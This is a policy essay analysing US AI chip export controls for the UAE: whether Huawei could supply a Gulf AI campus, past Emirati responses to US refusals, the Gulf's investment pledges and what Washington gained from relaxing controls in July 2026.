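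Huawei had not exported any AI chips when Trump announced the campus, according to *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Even Patel and colleagues, who strongly favor the deals, wrote that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell Ascend chips outside China. In the month of the announcement, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal.

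Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, so Kessler's ceiling may have been too low.

On paper, a 910C has about four-fifths the computing power of an Nvidia H100. Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips would equal at most 160,000 H100s, and the 600,000 planned for 2026 would equal about 480,000. The table shows how long Huawei would need to match the American computing power planned for Abu Dhabi if it sent every chip there.

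| Computing power to match | At Kessler's 2025 ceiling | At the output planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G42's 35,000 licensed chips | 7 months | 2 months |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 1.1–1.6 years | 5–6 months |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 5.5–8 years | 1.8–2.6 years |
| Whole five-gigawatt campus | 28–39 years | 9–13 years |

By 2026, Huawei could have supplied the first stage, but only by giving up about half a year's production. China is short of chips itself. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that a lack of computing power for inference holds back AI use in China, and that each chip shipped to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. Beijing might accept that for a showcase project of a few thousand chips, but it is unlikely to do so for a gigawatt of computing capacity.

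G42 would also have taken a legal risk by using Huawei's Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues note that in May 2025 the Commerce Department told industry that using them anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. That gave companies that wanted Nvidia's chips a strong reason to avoid Huawei's.

The argument could become stronger over time. If Huawei doubled its output every year after 2026, it would make about 4.8 million chips in 2029, nearly enough to match the whole campus. China's trouble getting chipmaking equipment and advanced memory makes that pace doubtful, but a policy meant to last decades has to allow for that possibility.

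The Trump administration also weakened its own case in December 2025, when it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips in China in exchange for a share of the revenue (The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*). The more Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, the more Ascend chips Huawei can spare for the Gulf. Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

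### How the UAE reacted to earlier refusals

The best precedent for Sacks's argument is armed drones. For years the United States declined to sell them to the UAE, partly because of an international agreement against the spread of missile technology. The UAE bought Chinese Wing Loong drones instead and used them in Libya. The United States lost the sale and had no say in how the UAE used the drones. The precedent is imperfect because China had drones ready to ship but didn't have a gigawatt's worth of AI chips.

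The UAE has also rejected American conditions. In late 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because Washington was worried about Huawei's role in the Emirati phone network. The UAE kept Huawei and ordered French jets.

American restrictions on AI chips had a different effect. *Trump's AI thaw*, a paper from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, reports that the 2023 license requirement delayed major Gulf projects, and that Chinese companies then offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. This supports Sacks's argument. But the paper adds that Gulf policymakers preferred American technology, and within weeks of the requirement taking effect, G42 promised to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers.

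The second test came in 2024, when Sheikh Tahnoun proposed a five-gigawatt cluster to the Biden administration. According to the Oman Observer, officials rejected it because they thought it would move American jobs and vital national security infrastructure abroad. The UAE kept lobbying rather than ordering a Chinese cluster, and Trump approved a similar plan in 2025.

Both cases show that the UAE would wait and make concessions while it still hoped to get American chips, which gave Washington a strong bargaining position. They do not show what would follow a permanent refusal, because G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers in the hope of getting those chips, and Sheikh Tahnoun knew that a presidential election was coming.

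### The Chinese ties that remain

CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether Trump would require G42 to stay away from Chinese technology firms, as Biden had. Other parts of the Emirati state kept their Chinese partners. Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, relied on cloud services from the Chinese company Tencent, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that the sovereign wealth funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China.

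Even G42's break with Huawei is in dispute. According to a Russian summary on Mail.ru of *Politico*'s July 2026 reporting, Commerce Department staff advised in 2025 against easing controls on the UAE, partly because G42 was using Huawei equipment and services. Senior officials, including Kessler, reportedly ignored the advice. The sources are anonymous, and the summary doesn't specify the equipment, which could be a minor network component or something much more important.

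American chips have therefore not kept Emirati money and business out of China. Lawfare warns that Gulf funds could replace the American investors Washington has restricted from backing Chinese chips and AI. But Huawei already has more domestic demand than it can meet, and money alone won't get it the equipment that other governments have blocked it from buying. For now, extra Gulf orders would help Huawei less than the third step assumes.

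The UAE's conduct in the war with Iran is the best evidence for the fourth step, American influence. The Emiratis carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. An American official said this proved the UAE was a reliable ally. However, the UAE had its own reasons to fight, because Iran was firing at Emirati cities.

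Sacks made a weaker argument from the war. He said in March 2026 that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centers if they were serving China (The National (2026)). But the confirmed strikes hit Amazon's sites, so they are not evidence about G42's customers.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who supports the partnership, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states want "growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep". If they succeed, American influence will shrink as the data centers multiply. He also sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and American cloud companies, and expects it to survive a Democratic Congress. That lock-in would also make it harder for Washington to carry out a threat.

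### Emirati money in American data centers

Supporters also argue that cheap Gulf money could pay for data centers in the United States as well as in Abu Dhabi. Besides the big cloud companies, Patel and colleagues point to more than 150 smaller companies that rent out AI chips and were borrowing at high rates.

In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. At $50 billion per gigawatt, building the Abu Dhabi campus's full capacity in the United States instead would cost $250 billion, less than a fifth of the pledge.

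The official figure for UAE investment so far is hard to believe. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that BIS, in the July rule, valued Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Direct investment normally means a stake of at least 10 percent in a business. By that definition, Japan was the largest foreign investor at the end of 2024, with about $800 billion, according to Commerce Department statistics. BIS's figure for the UAE probably includes ordinary shares and bonds held by its sovereign funds, many of them bought long before anyone proposed the campus. The figure does not measure progress on the $1.4 trillion.

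The identifiable data-center projects are much smaller. In May 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Core42 had a 10-megawatt data center in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State that could pass 200 megawatts in 2026. Core42's current expansion would bring the New York site to only 60 megawatts. According to EnterpriseAM, Core42 has also secured $550 million in financing from HSBC, a British bank, so some of its growth depends on outside financing.

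MGX has made larger commitments. Besides its stake in Stargate, it joined BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft in an October 2025 agreement to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Buying an existing company doesn't by itself add computing power, though the new owners may expand it faster than the previous owners would have.

It is also uncertain how much of this money depends on chips. MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, when G42 still needed a license for every shipment, and Emirati funds had been buying American assets for decades. The worst shortages in American construction are of turbines, transformers and grid connections, so Emirati capital helps a startup with poor credit more than it helps the country as a whole.

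Washington could once use export licenses to hold the UAE to its promise. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that future licenses would depend on how Emirati investments in the United States progressed. BIS gave up that leverage over approved buyers in July 2026, though it could still raise the matter when G42's status expires in April 2027.

### What Washington got for the July rule

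Leber and colleagues find it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls in July 2026. The UAE's gains are much clearer. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), it now has access to American technology that no other Middle Eastern state has, including Israel. Nvidia gained a customer with no quota on its purchases, and American cloud companies no longer face a licensing process that could take months.

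BIS cites the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments, all of which existed before the rule. The Wall Street Journal report also presents the change largely as a reward. After the war began, Emirati officials asked the White House for better treatment and pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. Rewarding an ally that has just fought beside American forces can be sensible, since other partners will notice. But the UAE made few new public commitments in exchange, and the plan to turn G42 into an American company has not been carried out.

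*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) judges the deals by whether Trump used America's "considerable leverage" to reduce the risks. The evidence about Huawei makes that test more demanding, because if China couldn't supply the campus, the UAE had no comparable offer and Washington could have asked for more. It could have insisted on a named outside auditor, a binding rule that Americans operate the machines, or limits on Emirati investment in Chinese chips. Sacks's argument is a good reason to sell the UAE some chips, but it doesn't explain why Washington should supply a five-gigawatt campus or give up its review of each shipment.

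Congress may soon ask the same officials to defend their policy. Elizabeth Warren, a critic of Lutnick's chip controls, will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January. Lutnick agreed on 3 December to testify about how Nvidia's technology reached China, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

### Moving American capacity offshore

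Some critics within the government objected to the campus even if it could be made perfectly secure. The New York Times spoke to nine current and former officials, who worried about leaks to China and about the world's largest data centers ending up in the Middle East. One Trump administration official said the most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the UAE. That now looks unlikely, given the delays in Abu Dhabi and the growth of American sites, but it was a reasonable fear in May 2025.

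Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, called building abroad "taking the easy way out" when the United States could speed up permits and improve its grid. Critics also pointed to lost construction jobs and tax revenue. These are real losses for the places that would have hosted the data centers, though some of the projects might have spent years waiting for power.

Chris McGuire, a former official in the Trump and Biden administrations, argued in July 2026 that selling more chips to the UAE would worsen the chip shortage and slow construction in the United States. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, praised the rule relaxing controls on AI chip exports to the UAE for keeping an ally in the American technology system (World Journal's *川普放寬阿聯AI晶片出口管制 國安鷹派憂中國走後門*). Feldman has a commercial interest, since G42 has been one of Cerebras's main customers.

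Whether McGuire is right depends on who uses the chips. If Microsoft installs them in Abu Dhabi for its own cloud, they still serve an American company. If G42 or an Emirati ministry buys them, fewer are left for American companies until Nvidia can make more. The leaked draft limited G42 to a fifth of the total, but the July rule has no such limit.

### Ordinary exports and strategic weapons

Later evidence will settle some of these disagreements. Huawei's exports will show whether China can supply a large foreign customer, and property and company records should show how much Emirati money has gone into new American data centers. People who expect AGI at very different times will still disagree about the policy.

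CSIS's *Export Controls* compares Sacks's argument to the debate over encryption in the 1990s. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption, and the industry replied that foreign customers would buy it elsewhere. The government had largely given in by 2000. The industry had good evidence, since a 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. But anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost, whereas Huawei can't make enough AI chips for China.

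If AI chips are an ordinary export, though, Smith is right to care most about market share. Customers who build on American chips and software may stay for decades, and refusing to sell to them over a remote danger would be an expensive mistake. Sacks seems to see AI this way. He wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong.

If AGI is two or three years away and gives its owner a decisive advantage, chips resemble strategic weapons, and control of computing power during those years matters far more than market share in 2040. Refusing the Gulf would also do little to help China on that timetable, because Huawei couldn't supply enough chips for a Gulf campus in time.

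The choice is hardest for someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s. By then the Abu Dhabi campus may be complete and Huawei may have chips to export, so both Aschenbrenner's warning and Sacks's could apply. That possibility is a reason to sell the chips in stages, under licenses that Washington can stop renewing, so that the UAE would risk losing its supply by turning to China.
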